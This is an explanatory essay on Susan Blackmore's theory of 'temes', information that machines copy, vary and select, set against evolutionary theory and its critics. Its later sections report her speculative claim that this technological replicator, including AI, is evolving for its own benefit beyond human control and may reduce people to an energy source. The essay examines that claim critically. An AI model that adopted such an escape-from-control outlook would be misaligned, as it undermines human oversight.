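# Technological replicators ("temes") and whether machine-copied information could escape human control

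## Replicators, memes and the conditions for natural selection

A teme is a piece of information that machines copy, vary and select, without a person doing any of these. The British psychologist Susan Blackmore coined the word for what she regards as the third replicator to appear on Earth, after genes and memes. Memes are the tunes, skills and stories that people copy from one another. Her claim raises a worry about control, because if digital information evolves by natural selection, the information with features that lead to more copying will spread whether or not anyone wants more of it. This worry involves several separate questions. Temes might be a new class of replicator and still depend on people for every copy, or they might last without people and still be easy to switch off. The terms for distinguishing these possibilities come from evolutionary theory of the 1970s and 1980s,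 most of which concerned genes and organisms.

### Three conditions

Charles Darwin presented natural selection as a struggle for existence among living things. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced it to three conditions, a version that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited. The first is variation, meaning that members of a population differ in form, function or behaviour. Second, the variation must affect reproduction, so that in a given environment some variants survive and multiply at higher rates than others. The third is heredity, which for Lewontin means a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to later generations. He wrote that a population will evolve while all three conditions hold.

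A small calculation illustrates the conditions for natural selection. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two variants, A and B. In every round, A multiplies by 1.1, while B only replaces itself. After *t* rounds, the ratio of A to B is (1.1/1.0)^*t*. That is about 2.6 to 1 after ten rounds and about 117 to 1 after fifty, when A makes up more than 99% of the population. A still takes over if it starts out rare, but it takes longer. If there is one A among a million Bs at the start, the two variants are equal in number after about 145 rounds, and A outnumbers B by about 117 to 1 fifty rounds later.

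Only the ratio between the two rates matters. If both variants were dying out, with A falling to 0.99 of its number each round and B to 0.90, A would take over the shrinking population at the same pace. Selection also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Darwin arrived at the idea through Malthus's essay on overpopulation, but Lewontin pointed out that two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

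The effect disappears if any one condition is missing. If every member of the population is an A, the population grows but its make-up stays the same. If A and B differ only in colour, and colour does not affect how fast they multiply, their proportions change only by chance. Without heredity, A might still leave more offspring than B, but suppose a coin toss decided whether each offspring was an A or a B, whatever its parent was. The population would then return to roughly half and half in every round, and A's advantage would never accumulate.

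Whether a difference affects reproduction also depends on the surroundings. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with an enzyme that copies it and a supply of its building blocks. Occasional copying errors produced mutant molecules, and under some conditions the mutants took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With that chemical in the tube, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than 1,400 to 1 after 41 minutes, if supplies lasted. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage. The molecules evolved even though nothing in the tube was alive and the experimenters had provided the enzyme that copied them.

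### Replicators and vehicles

Lewontin's conditions describe a population. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins asked instead what lasts as individuals reproduce and die. An individual deer does not last, and sexual reproduction breaks up its exact combination of genes in the next generation, but a stretch of genetic information can persist as copies. Dawkins chose the word "replicator" to cover genes and anything else that played the same role. He later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) records.

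Dawkins gave successful replicators three properties. Longevity is how long a replicator lasts, mostly as a type that survives through its copies, because no single molecule of DNA lasts very long (when a cell copies a gene and divides, each new cell gets only half of the original material). Fecundity is the rate at which a replicator produces copies, which is what differs between 1.1 and 1.0 in the calculation above. Fidelity is how closely a copy matches its original. Copying errors supply the variation that selection works on, so perfect fidelity would stop evolution, but when fidelity is very poor, nothing is stable enough to accumulate.

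Something can be a replicator even if other things do the copying. Genes replicate only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery, and the encyclopedia compares them to a page in a photocopier, where the machine does all the work and the user cares only about the text. The word "replicator" suggests unaided copying, and some critics read Dawkins that way, but no biologist believes that a strand of DNA on a glass slide would start multiplying. Information in computers never copies itself unaided either, but that is no reason to deny that it is a replicator.

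The definition is broad enough to include any page that has been photocopied. Dawkins narrowed it with two distinctions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) describes. A replicator is active if it has some causal influence on its own chances of being copied, and passive otherwise. It is germ-line if it could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, and dead-end otherwise. For example, the DNA in a hen's egg is germ-line, while the DNA in her wing is dead-end. Dawkins expected adaptations to build up only around replicators that are both active and germ-line, because only in these can a feature that increases copying do so again in the next generation. People arguing about whether something is "a new replicator" nearly always mean this restricted kind.

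Genes mostly influence their own copying indirectly, through bodies. A gene that makes a deer slightly faster becomes more common because faster deer escape more predators and leave more fawns. Dawkins called such a body a vehicle, a fairly distinct entity that houses replicators and works to preserve and propagate them. The philosopher David Hull thought the term was too closely modelled on genes inside organisms. It suggests something passive that its occupants steer, and it implies that replicators produce their effects by building a body around themselves. In 1980 Hull proposed the term "interactor" instead, for anything that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others.

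Hull's term has the advantage that one thing can fill both roles. Some stretches of DNA multiply within a genome because of their own chemical properties, with no help from any effect on the body, and they are replicator and interactor at once. Dawkins himself came to think that vehicles hardly mattered to the theory, and in 1994 he wrote that he had coined the word "not to praise it but to bury it". (Some philosophers would go further and drop replicators too, on the ground that Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents.)

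### What "selfish" means

The title of Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* has caused a lot of confusion, because genes have no motives. Dawkins meant that features that increase a replicator's rate of copying become more common, whether they help, harm or have no effect on the organism, the species or anything else.

The effect on the organism is usually good, since an organism that dies before reproducing passes on no copies of the gene. The meaning of the word is clearest when a gene spreads despite harming the organism. Lewontin described such a case in the house mouse. Each chromosome in a pair normally has an even chance of being passed to a given offspring. Certain gene variants pass to more than half of a male's offspring when he carries one copy, apparently because the sperm that carry them survive better. A mouse with two copies dies or is sterile. The variant still spreads until the losses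 among mice with two copies offset its advantage in the sperm. A small population in which every mouse came to have two copies would die out. The chemistry of sperm survival is enough to explain all of this without any intent.

The same reasoning explains why selfish replicators do not imply selfish organisms. Cooperation and altruism have evolved in many species, including humans, because genes that promote them leave more copies in the right circumstances. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who did much to extend Dawkins's ideas beyond biology, framed the test as the question *cui bono?* (who benefits?). Biologists of Dawkins's school answer that it is ultimately always the replicator, where "benefits" means only that more copies of it exist later.

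### Memes

Near the end of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins argued that human culture already contained a second replicator. He wanted a noun for "a unit of cultural transmission, or a unit of imitation", and shortened the Greek-derived *mimeme* to "meme" so that it would sound like "gene". His examples included tunes, catchphrases, fashions in clothing and ways of making pots. Internet memes take their name from this idea but are only a small part of what it covers.

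His original phrase is loose, because culture passes between people in several ways and not all of them are imitation. Blackmore adopts only the narrower half of it, so for her a meme is whatever one person imitates from another. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, uses animal behaviour to show what this excludes. Yawning spreads through a room, but each person already knew how to yawn, so nobody has copied anything. In England, from 1921, people found small birds tearing open the foil tops of milk bottles to get at the cream. The habit spread from village to village, but perhaps not by imitation. These birds already tear at bark and leaves, and a jagged foil top may have drawn other birds to a bottle, where they discovered the cream for themselves. If so, the birds had a tradition but not a meme. A meme requires the learner to acquire the form of the behaviour from somebody else, because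 only then can variations in the form pass down a line of copies.

Blackmore applies the technical sense of "selfish" to memes without changing it. In her view, memes that help their carriers and memes that harm them both spread because people keep copying them. Her most striking case is the European witch trials, in which courts executed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. She relies on work by Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry, who examined the very large hunts around the German city of Trier and asked who gained. The trials were slow and expensive, the persecutors did not profit, and whole communities suffered. Hofhuis and Boudry concluded that the beliefs about witches benefited no one and persisted because of features that helped them spread. This argument works by elimination, so it depends on how complete their list of possible human beneficiaries is. Even so, the case shows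 what a selfish meme would look like, if any exist.

Many researchers doubt that culture contains replicators. They object that ideas change too much in transmission to count as copies, and that culture does not divide into units. It is also unclear what would count as a meme and what as its vehicle. With a cake recipe, the replicator might be the written text, the instructions in the cook's head or the cake. Dawkins drew no line between memes and their products in 1976, but in 1982 he confined memes to brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars have largely abandoned the memetic approach, though other theories of cultural evolution have absorbed some of its insights. The best known of those theories treats culture as an adaptation that ultimately serves human genes, a view Blackmore rejects.

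In an earlier chapter, *The meme's eye view*, Blackmore argued that nobody needs to prove that memes exist, because Dawkins defined them as the things people imitate, and people plainly do imitate things. This shows that memes exist as things people copy, but leaves open whether they are replicators in the restricted sense, with lines of descent long and faithful enough for selection to build anything. Blackmore accepts that this has to be argued separately, and she thinks cumulative human culture is the evidence for it.

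### Why the material is supposed not to matter

The step from genes to memes, and any later step to machines, depends on the idea that natural selection can occur in any material. Lewontin's conditions already supported this idea because they specify no mechanism of inheritance. He remarked that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes, other parts of the cell or culture. Dawkins generalised this into what he called universal Darwinism, the view that evolution follows wherever there is copying with variation and selection, on this planet or another.

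Dennett gave the idea its most abstract form. According to *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning, 2024), he treats natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure of simple steps that leads to its result no matter what carries them out. A sorting method, for example, works equally well on playing cards, library books and names in a database. Dennett calls this substrate neutrality. If he is right, whether something can evolve doesn't depend on whether it is made of DNA or is alive.

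The claim is only that evolution will occur in any material *if* the conditions hold, which does not help us find out whether they do. Schoenmakers and colleagues discuss a research programme that explains the variety of business firms by natural selection. Its critics reply that firms do not reproduce, so a collection of similar companies is not a population of parents and offspring, however much they compete. The philosopher James Griesemer similarly objects that a theory stripped of every concrete mechanism may no longer explain how the copied thing produces its effects in an actual case. Anyone who claims that a new sort of thing evolves therefore has to show what the population consists of, what counts as a copy of what, and which differences change the rate of copying.

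A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. It is stored as a file, and computers can copy files exactly. An AI model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Developers produce the weights through training, an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in response to examples or performance scores. Anyone with the file of weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model. An agent is an AI model set up to take actions with software tools over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files or starting other programs.

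## The teme: Blackmore's definition and her argument

Blackmore did not originally think technology needed its own replicator. In *The Meme Machine* (1999), she used the word "meme" for any information copied between people, or between people and objects such as books and computers. A song was a meme whether the listener picked it up from a singer or a compact disc. She often wondered whether websites and high-tech goods deserved a different name from speech, skills and religions, but she never found a principled way to separate them, so she used one term for all of them rather than draw a false distinction.

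### From "meme" to "teme"

She changed her mind when the editors of a NASA volume, *Cosmos and Culture*, asked her to write about memes elsewhere in the universe. In her chapter, *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (2010), which she submitted in December 2007, she concluded that there was an important boundary after all, between information that human brains copy and information that technology copies. She called the second kind "technological memes", or "temes" for short.

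Thinking about other planets also led her to an equation. In 1961 the astrophysicist Frank Drake had proposed a formula for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that could communicate with us, and one of its terms was for intelligence. Blackmore left intelligence out and counted replicators instead:

*N* = *n* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *L*

Here *N* is the number of such civilisations and *n* is the number of planets in the galaxy. A first replicator survives on a fraction *f*₁ of the planets, a second survives on a fraction *f*₂ of those, and a third survives on a fraction *f*₃ of the planets that have a second. *L* is the fraction of a planet's life for which the third replicator lasts. If one planet in ten got through each of the three stages, only one in a thousand would have a third replicator. Blackmore gave no values because nobody knows them, and the equation is not evidence that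 Earth has a third replicator.

The equation expresses her view that every new replicator is dangerous. It may die out, or it may destroy the replicators it grew from. She thinks memes could have destroyed humans. In her account, imitation drove our ancestors' brains to grow, and a large brain uses about 20% of the body's energy for 2% of its weight and makes childbirth risky.

The word "teme" reached a wide audience through Blackmore's lecture at the TED conference in February 2008, *Memes and "temes"* (Blackmore, 2008). She said that for "true temes", the copying, variation and selection must all happen outside humans, and she thought that we were "nearly there". In *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, a note she wrote just after the conference, Blackmore used a looser definition. She wrote that we already have plenty of temes, and that the information copied by books, phones, computers and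 the Internet is the beginning of the third replicator. By this looser definition, the printing press was already producing early temes. Two years later she had settled on the strict condition, which excludes books because they cannot copy, vary or select anything.

Blackmore presented the idea to readers of *New Scientist* in the summer of 2009, in *The Third Replicator* (Blackmore, 2009). She did not name the replicator, as Skepticblog's *Memes and the Singularity* (2009) noted, and the magazine invited suggestions for a name. In August 2010 she published a fuller essay in the *New York Times* and on On the Human, a website of the National Humanities Center in the United States. She made most of her important clarifications in a long exchange with readers on that website.

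Blackmore was never happy with the name "teme", because people confused it with "team". Readers sent in dozens of alternatives, and her favourites were "threme" and "treme". She reluctantly went back to "teme" in 2013, then switched to "treme" in 2014 without changing the idea behind the word. She described the switch as a small memetic experiment to see which word would spread.

### Two definitions

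Blackmore had not formally defined a teme before the 2010 exchange, when Alan Winfield, who was writing about robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, asked her for a more rigorous definition. He doubted that the new word was needed. He pointed out that most of what is on the Internet is newspapers, gossip, music and photographs in digital form, which is ordinary human culture. He thought the indexes behind search engines were a better candidate, since computers generate them for other computers to use. But Wikipedia's machine-made information would take a completely different form from Facebook's or Google's, so he could not see a single phenomenon comparable to culture, and he thought it was too early to argue about a name.

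In reply Blackmore, in *Temes*, offered two definitions:

- A teme is "information copied, varied and selected by machine".
- A teme is "the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select digital information".

She added that people do not count as machines for this purpose. She thought both versions contained the essential point, but only the second requires the information to be digital. Winfield's own robots show why this matters. They move about and imitate one another's behaviour, and because each robot has to rely on what it can see and hear, the imitations are imperfect. The robots also choose which of the behaviours they have observed to perform. Behaviours therefore vary, some get copied more than others, and traits of an early version are still recognisable after several rounds of imitation. Winfield regarded this as memetic evolution, and suggested that the robots might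 be teme machines in their own right. (Their batteries lasted about an hour and a half.)

Blackmore agreed that the robots may be among the first autonomous teme machines under the broader definition. They do not qualify under the digital definition, because they pass movement and sound to one another. She asked Winfield whether she should keep the word "digital".

Blackmore has a reason, within her own theory, to drop the requirement that temes be digital. If natural selection can work in any material, it shouldn't matter whether machines exchange files or gestures. The reason to keep the requirement is that computers copy digital information very accurately, which is a large part of why she expects temes to evolve so fast.

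The digital definition also requires a teme to be a replicator. It therefore assumes something Blackmore's critics want her to prove, that machines copy information accurately enough, and over enough generations, for selection to accumulate changes. The broader definition leaves that open, so it is better for testing her claim.

### The argument in four premises

Her case, put together from these texts, has four premises:

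1. Information copied with variation and selection evolves.
2. A new replicator begins when a product of the last one starts to copy, vary and select a new kind of information, as humans did when they began to imitate.
3. Networked computers are beginning to copy, vary and select digital information.
4. Replicators evolve for their own spread, whatever the effect on anything else.

She concludes that a third replicator is emerging, and that people are a stepping stone to it and cannot control it.

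Blackmore's argument rests on universal Darwinism, the premise that copied information evolves. According to this theory, when information is copied with variation and selection, design must appear, even without a plan or a designer. In her TED lecture, Blackmore said "must" was her favourite word in the theory. Some theorists dispute whether evolution needs replicators at all, and others ask how faithful the copying has to be.

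Blackmore's premise about how a new replicator begins is the original part of her argument, and she arrived at it slowly. In the 2010 exchange she says she felt intuitively that digital information was something new, "but logic found no reason why". She went back to the conditions for evolution and decided that a new replicator requires a new means of copying, with variation and selection, as well as a new kind of information. A film differs from a folk tale in many ways, but both are memes if people make them, choose between them and pass them on.

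One of her readers, Hans-Cees Speel, asked how temes differ from laws, religions and governments, which also get out of hand and do things nobody intended. Blackmore replied that these are still memes, "whether harmful, helpful, under our control or not". Her distinction therefore depends on who or what does the copying, varying and selecting, not on whether the result is under human control. She needs a separate argument to show that temes lead to a loss of control.

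Blackmore models her premise on the step from genes to memes. Genes built bodies, which are their vehicles. One ape then began to copy sounds, skills and habits from its companions, and so became copying machinery for memes. Memes in turn led people to build computers, which carry and store memes. If computers now begin to vary and select the information they copy, they too will have become copying machinery for a new replicator. Blackmore's general rule is that "the vehicle of one replicator becomes the replication machinery for the next."

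She also expects the new replicator to change the machinery that copies it. She compares memes to a parasite that gradually came to live in symbiosis with its host. In her account, people who were better at imitating did better in a world full of memes, so genes for larger brains spread. Likewise, she expects temes to change people and draw ever more energy and equipment into computing.

The two steps differ in ways that weaken the analogy. An imitating ape could do all three jobs itself by watching a skill, performing it slightly differently and choosing whether to repeat it. In technology the jobs are mostly spread over separate devices and people. Blackmore notes in the NASA chapter, for example, that books do not come with printing presses. She suspects that later teme machines will have all three processes built in. Apes could also reproduce, whereas computers cannot yet make more computers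 without people. Blackmore treats that ability as a later step.

Blackmore's evidence that computers are beginning to do all three jobs comes mostly from search engines. A person types a query, and software selects and ranks pages using the links between pages and the record of many earlier searches. She regards the results as a new combination of items that a machine has selected. Her other examples from 2010 include programs that recombine old texts into essays or poems, translation software, automatically generated spam websites, spam filters, and computer viruses that keep circulating after their makers abandon them.

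Each of these involves copying, varying or selecting, but it is less clear that any one piece of information goes through all three repeatedly. A page of search results usually produces no further copies, because somebody reads it and the next search starts from the index rather than from that page. The abandoned viruses seem more promising because each copy can produce more copies, but it is doubtful whether those copies vary.

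Blackmore's argument assumes that replicators are "selfish" in Dawkins's technical sense, meaning that they evolve for their own spread. She says in the lecture that temes do not care about us or the planet because they are only information. She concludes from this that we are wrong to think we created the Internet for our own benefit. In her view, people keep building and powering computers because temes that lead to more computing get copied more. Whether that is right depends on how far people decide what gets copied, as they do when they breed animals.

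In Blackmore's account, people play a different role for each replicator. They are vehicles for genes, the machinery that copies and selects memes, and a stepping stone for temes. She thinks they may end up as little more than a source of energy for temes, and compares this future to the history of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply them with energy. Mitochondria were free-living bacteria until larger cells absorbed them.

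The four premises are not enough to establish the claim about control. A reader called Jim suggested that as people merge with their technology they will gain direct control over evolution. Blackmore answered that nobody can gain control over "a vast dynamic process from the inside". She said people will affect the process, as they already affect biological evolution through genetic engineering and cloning, but will never control it. She asserts this without argument, and the comparison with biology does not obviously support her, since affecting the evolution of a species may be enough to prevent a particular harm.

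### Copying the product and copying the instructions

Blackmore's rule that a vehicle of one replicator becomes copying machinery for the next assumes that memes have vehicles, but memeticists have never agreed on which things are memes and which are their vehicles. Blackmore thinks this question had no answer for most of human history, because memes did not yet have stable vehicles. She explains how memes acquired them by distinguishing two ways of copying, which she first set out in *The Meme Machine*.

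Blackmore's example is a recipe for figgy pudding. Frederick follows the written recipe, makes a mess of the pudding and passes the recipe on to Frances. Frances does not inherit his mistakes, because she copies the instructions. Here the recipe is like a gene and the pudding is like a body. But if Frances has no recipe and learns by watching Frederick cook, she may copy whatever he does wrong, and the thing copied is no longer separate from the thing made.

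The difference grows along a chain of cooks. Suppose each cook has a one in ten chance of introducing a mistake, and nobody ever corrects one. If each learns by watching the previous cook, the chance that the method is still intact after twenty cooks is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each cook instead receives a perfect copy of the recipe, the twentieth pudding has a 90% chance of being right, the same as the first. A cook's mistake then affects only that cook's pudding, and only changes to the recipe itself reach later cooks.

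Living things mostly copy instructions, so a deer that loses a leg does not have three-legged fawns. Blackmore suggests that new replicators begin by copying products and move towards copying instructions, because copying instructions preserves successful designs better. She thinks the transition from RNA to DNA, early in the history of life, was a similar change.

In her view, culture is now partway through the same change. People who admire a table almost always buy another from the same production line rather than cut down a tree to make one like it. Factories build cars from existing designs rather than by copying the cars already on the road. The cars compete for buyers, and their sales determine how many more the factory makes, so they act as vehicles for the design. Recorded music works the same way, because a listener who likes a song downloads the file rather than learning to sing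 it.

William Benzon, who writes about cultural evolution, objected to Blackmore's treatment of live music. He said that a jazz performance is clearly a vehicle, because audiences judge performances and the ones they like lead to more of the same kind. Blackmore replied that a vehicle must be separate from an accurately copied line of information, and that jazz has no such line. Benzon asked what selection acts on. Blackmore's test is stricter because it also asks what gets copied, and it fits the biological case better.

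The distinction lets Blackmore count manufactured goods, including computers, as the vehicles her theory needs. It does not show that computers have become copying machinery for a new replicator. She herself says temes are "even newer and further behind" than memes in the move to copying instructions.

### What she conceded in 2010

At the start of the essay, Blackmore warns that she is putting her case in its strongest form so that people can argue about it. Her replies to readers are much more cautious. She agreed with Winfield that nearly everything on the Internet consisted of memes, because people had put it there for other people. Items nearly always spread, she wrote, because somebody found them funny, useful or interesting enough to tell others about. She guessed that the amount of material that machines really did copy, vary and select was "tiny but growing".

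When another reader, David Ellis, described using search engines to follow up ideas, Blackmore asked whether this involved temes, since he was still the one wanting and choosing the information. She told him the crucial step would be artificial systems doing similar searches for their own purposes. This is a stricter test than the one in her essay, where she counted a search engine's selection of pages as a sign of the third replicator.

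She also accepted that temes still depended on people, for example to run the power stations. In the NASA chapter, Blackmore lists what temes would need to continue if humans died out: computer systems that repair themselves, power stations that maintain themselves, and artificial systems that choose which new technology to build. In the abstract of a 2009 essay for the website Edge, *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines*, she calls the arrival of machines that replicate themselves "the step that will change everything". In her 2008 lecture, she said this was coming but not close. She thought people and machines were already merging through brain implants and drugs.

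At the end of the exchange, Blackmore said the test of the idea would be whether it yielded testable predictions or improved our understanding of what is happening. She did not offer a prediction of her own, but she invited experts to answer questions such as how much of the world's storage holds information that machines copy, vary and select by themselves, and how much processing power goes into handling it.

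### Later statements on AI

In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, an October 2014 abstract for a conference in Cologne, Blackmore (2014) writes that machines can already copy, store, vary and select digital information without us. She then asks whether any information yet goes through all of these processes without human intervention, and her answer is still "I do not know." Machines could carry out each process without any single line of information evolving if, for example, one machine copied files, another altered them and a third ranked them.

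She adds that if such information existed, we would not know about it, "by definition", except through its use of energy and computing resources. She calls it "dark information". But this does not follow from either of her definitions. Both require machines to do the copying, varying and selecting, but an engineer could still look at the files. Such information may be hard to find among everything else in storage, but that is a practical problem. If temes were undetectable by definition, her questions about storage would have no answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could test the theory.

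Less than a year later, in September 2015, the *Guardian* published a much more confident article by her. In the text reproduced in Adom Online's *It’s too late to give machines ethics*, she writes that temes are "already evolving way beyond our control" and that AI is evolving for its own benefit. Her evidence had changed much less since 2010 than her conclusion. Her main example is again Google, though she adds that software can also use search engines, copy what they select and pass it on to other programs, and that some programs combine parts of others. These additions matter because they describe chains of copying without a person at each link. But she gives no example of a particular piece of information evolving through such a chain, and no measurement of how common the chains are.

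In the article, Blackmore also replies to people who were then warning about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis, of the AI company DeepMind, wanted developers to give advanced machines suitable goals and values. Blackmore thinks this mistakes the threat. She is worried about the whole network of hardware, software and data, which has no single designer and no place to put a set of values. In *The Next Replicator*, an essay for Edge, Blackmore (2015) argues that human thinking developed because memes redesigned our brains, and that machine thinking is developing because the next replicator is taking over digital machinery. She does not expect engineers to decide how such machines will think or what will motivate them.

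In her 2018 lectures, Blackmore applied the theory to the future of AI. In *Memes and Tremes*, the abstract for a lecture in Melbourne, Blackmore (2018) says she believes that silicon-based technology is already copying, varying and selecting digital information, and at an increasing speed. She also suggests that a third replicator is emerging and evolving new types of intelligence, but describes this as speculation.

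## Whether evolution needs replicators, and how faithful the copying must be

The premise that information evolves when there is copying, variation and selection is slightly stronger than Lewontin's conditions. Blackmore, following Dawkins, requires copies, whereas Lewontin only required offspring to resemble their parents. Most of her critics accept that culture evolves in some sense, but they doubt that people copy ideas at all, or copy them accurately enough. Some also think that biologists should never have built the general theory around copying. Nearly all of these critics were considering memes, and several of their objections apply differently to computer files.

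### Reproducers instead of replicators

The philosopher of biology John Wilkins quickly answered Blackmore's *New Scientist* article in a blog post, *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). Wilkins had been a firm meme enthusiast and wrote his first papers about memes, but he came to think that culture contains almost nothing like a gene. Genes have a code, and alternative versions of a gene compete for the same place on a chromosome. Wearing a baseball cap backwards, one of Dawkins's examples, involves no code and no competition of that kind. Wilkins asks whether the cap has to point exactly 180 degrees from the front or whether some variation is allowed. If nobody can say, there is no way to tell whether the next wearer has copied the habit accurately.

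Wilkins thinks Dawkins took a special case, the genetics of the few organisms that biologists had studied closely, and turned it into the general theory. He would start from "reproducers", a term he takes from Griesemer for material things that cause other things like themselves to exist. Griesemer also requires some of the parent's material to end up in the offspring, as happens when a cell divides. Wilkins requires only a causal connection that makes offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. This difference matters for temes because no material passes between computers when one copies a file from another, so files fail Griesemer's test but pass Wilkins's.

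Godfrey-Smith developed a similar approach in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He begins with a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on some of their differences, and he treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A population is a clearer case when inheritance is reliable and when small changes in a member's form usually make only small differences to how well it reproduces. He also includes things that need outside machinery to reproduce, which he calls scaffolded reproducers. Viruses and chromosomes are examples, and a computer file would also fit this category.

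In *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*, a chapter she had submitted before Wilkins wrote his post, Blackmore (2010) answers critics who expect memes to be like genes. She says that only some memes are discrete, and that people copy printed text very accurately but dance steps poorly. Genes have had about four billion years to settle into an accurate system, while memes have had a few million at most. This is a fair reply, but it concedes a good deal to Wilkins, because it accepts that many memes are not copied accurately. Temes hardly need this defence, because a file is a string of digits and two files either match or they don't.

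Wilkins also argues that the entire system has to reproduce, because DNA does nothing on its own. The same applies to files, whose system includes computers and, at present, the people who run them. Even so, his view is closer to Blackmore's than his tone suggests. He writes that if we make reproducers, they will evolve too. He objects mainly to her treating this as a great event, since he considers every new species a new kind of reproducer.

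### Unreliable learners and reliable populations

Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who build mathematical models of cultural evolution, argued in 2008 that replicators are sufficient for cultural evolution but not necessary. A population can keep a tradition going even when each person learns it quite inaccurately.

Suppose everyone in a village bakes bread by the same method, and anyone who watches a baker mistakes it for a particular other method one time in five. If each newcomer learns from a single baker, a fifth of them get it wrong. If each newcomer watches eleven bakers and adopts the method most of them seem to use, only about 1.2% get it wrong, as long as the mistakes are independent. Following the majority removes most of the errors, even though each observation is no more accurate than before.

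Conformity also makes it hard for new improvements to spread. A better method that only one baker in eleven uses will nearly always lose to the majority's method. So a population of conformists needs another bias, such as a tendency to copy successful bakers, before selection can accumulate improvements.

Blackmore's reply to an earlier book by Richerson and Boyd misses this argument. They had said that cultural variants are not replicators, because imitation is prone to error and people are selective about what they learn. Blackmore takes them to mean that a replicator must copy itself perfectly, and she answers that perfect copying would leave no variation and so no evolution. She is right about that, but Richerson and Boyd think culture evolves without replicators. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, the anthropologist Francisco Gil-White rejects the assumption, shared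 by memeticists and some of their critics, that Darwinian explanations require replication. This assumption leads memeticists to insist on the word "replication", and it leads those critics to reject Darwinian explanations of culture because ideas do not copy perfectly.

### A code that is both read and copied

The psychologist Liane Gabora goes further and denies that replicators are even sufficient. In *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013), a reply to Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, she argues that Dawkins's idea leaves out a distinction on which natural selection depends, between two ways of using a code. *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change* (Gabora, 2013) takes the distinction from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out what a machine would need to build another like itself. One part of the machine reads the code as instructions and builds the new machine.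 Another part copies the code without reading it and passes the copy on, so that the new machine can also reproduce. Living things use DNA in both ways.

This arrangement keeps changes to the body out of the code, so the deer that loses a leg does not pass on the loss. According to Gabora, natural selection works only because organisms discard nearly all such acquired changes. Changes within a lifetime happen much faster than changes between generations, so if offspring inherited both, the slow effect of selection would hardly show. Culture keeps acquired changes. Once somebody had put a handle on a cup, later cups could have handles. If cooks adjust a recipe every week and pass it on once a year, they make 52 rounds of deliberate adjustments for every round of selection between cooks. Cultural products also don't contain a code in von Neumann's sense. A city plan contains instructions for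 a city, but the city does not produce more city plans.

Blackmore answers that the idea of acquired characteristics makes sense only where a replicator has a separate body to acquire them, and gossip passed on by word of mouth has none. But this doesn't answer the point about speed. People reshape gossip as they retell it, and whatever we call this reshaping, it may explain more of the result than selection does.

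Spiegelman's test-tube experiments provide a better reply. An enzyme copied the RNA in his tubes, and the mutants that multiplied faster took over, although nothing used the RNA as instructions for building anything. This was natural selection without a self-assembly code, so natural selection does not require von Neumann's arrangement. Evolving anything as complicated as an organism may still require it. Gabora thinks that early life evolved by a looser exchange of parts, and that natural selection emerged from this later.

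Software comes closer to meeting her demand than a recipe does. A computer can run a program file as instructions, and can also copy it without running it. A running program may change a lot in the computer's working memory, but these changes disappear when it stops unless something saves them, and the file stays the same. Similarly, using an AI model ordinarily leaves its weights unchanged. However, the file lacks instructions for building the computer, whereas von Neumann's self-building machine would have had instructions for building itself.

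### Ideas rebuilt in each mind

In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued that a series of nearly identical items, each causing the next, may still lack the kind of inheritance memetics needs. Laughter is an easy case, because it spreads in the same way as yawning. In Sperber's more difficult example, which Blackmore describes, two drawings pass down a chain of people, each copying the previous person's version. One drawing is a scribble, and its copies drift further and further from the original. The other is a slightly wonky five-pointed star, whose copies stay close to a normal star because people recognise the shape and draw the star they already know.

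So the drawing that stays the same is the one people copy least. Sperber and Nicolas Claidière make a similar point using the example of a student taking notes, in a passage quoted in *Is cultural evolution different because it is constructive?* (2014). If the lecturer misspells a word on the board, the student writes it correctly because she reconstructs it from what she knows. The anthropologist Scott Atran argued in *The trouble with memes* that accurate transmission is the exception in culture and ideas change constantly as people communicate them.

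This is a serious problem for selection, because differences that nobody inherits cannot accumulate. Suppose one person in the chain draws a star with an unusually long arm and everyone who sees it likes it. The next person still draws an ordinary star, so the long arm disappears however popular it was.

Dawkins thought the star supported the case for memes. He proposed asking someone who had not seen the drawings made to put them in order. They could probably order the scribbles, but they could not order the stars, because errors do not build up from one star to the next. He called such copying self-normalising. Digital equipment does something similar when it reads a slightly weak signal as a definite 1 or 0, which removes the small error. Whether such copying is faithful depends on which difference we have in mind. A chain of people who know stars and hearts will pass on the difference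 between a star and a heart, but not the difference between two stars.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whose work Blackmore uses in her defence, distinguishes replication from triggering by whether the message is new to the receiver. A yawn only triggers something the receiver could already do. A joke also relies on words the listener already knows, but it puts them in a new order, which the listener has to get from the teller. Boudry counts this as replication, however roundabout, so prior knowledge can be part of the copying equipment. His test works for jokes and most news, but it doesn't clearly put the star in either category.

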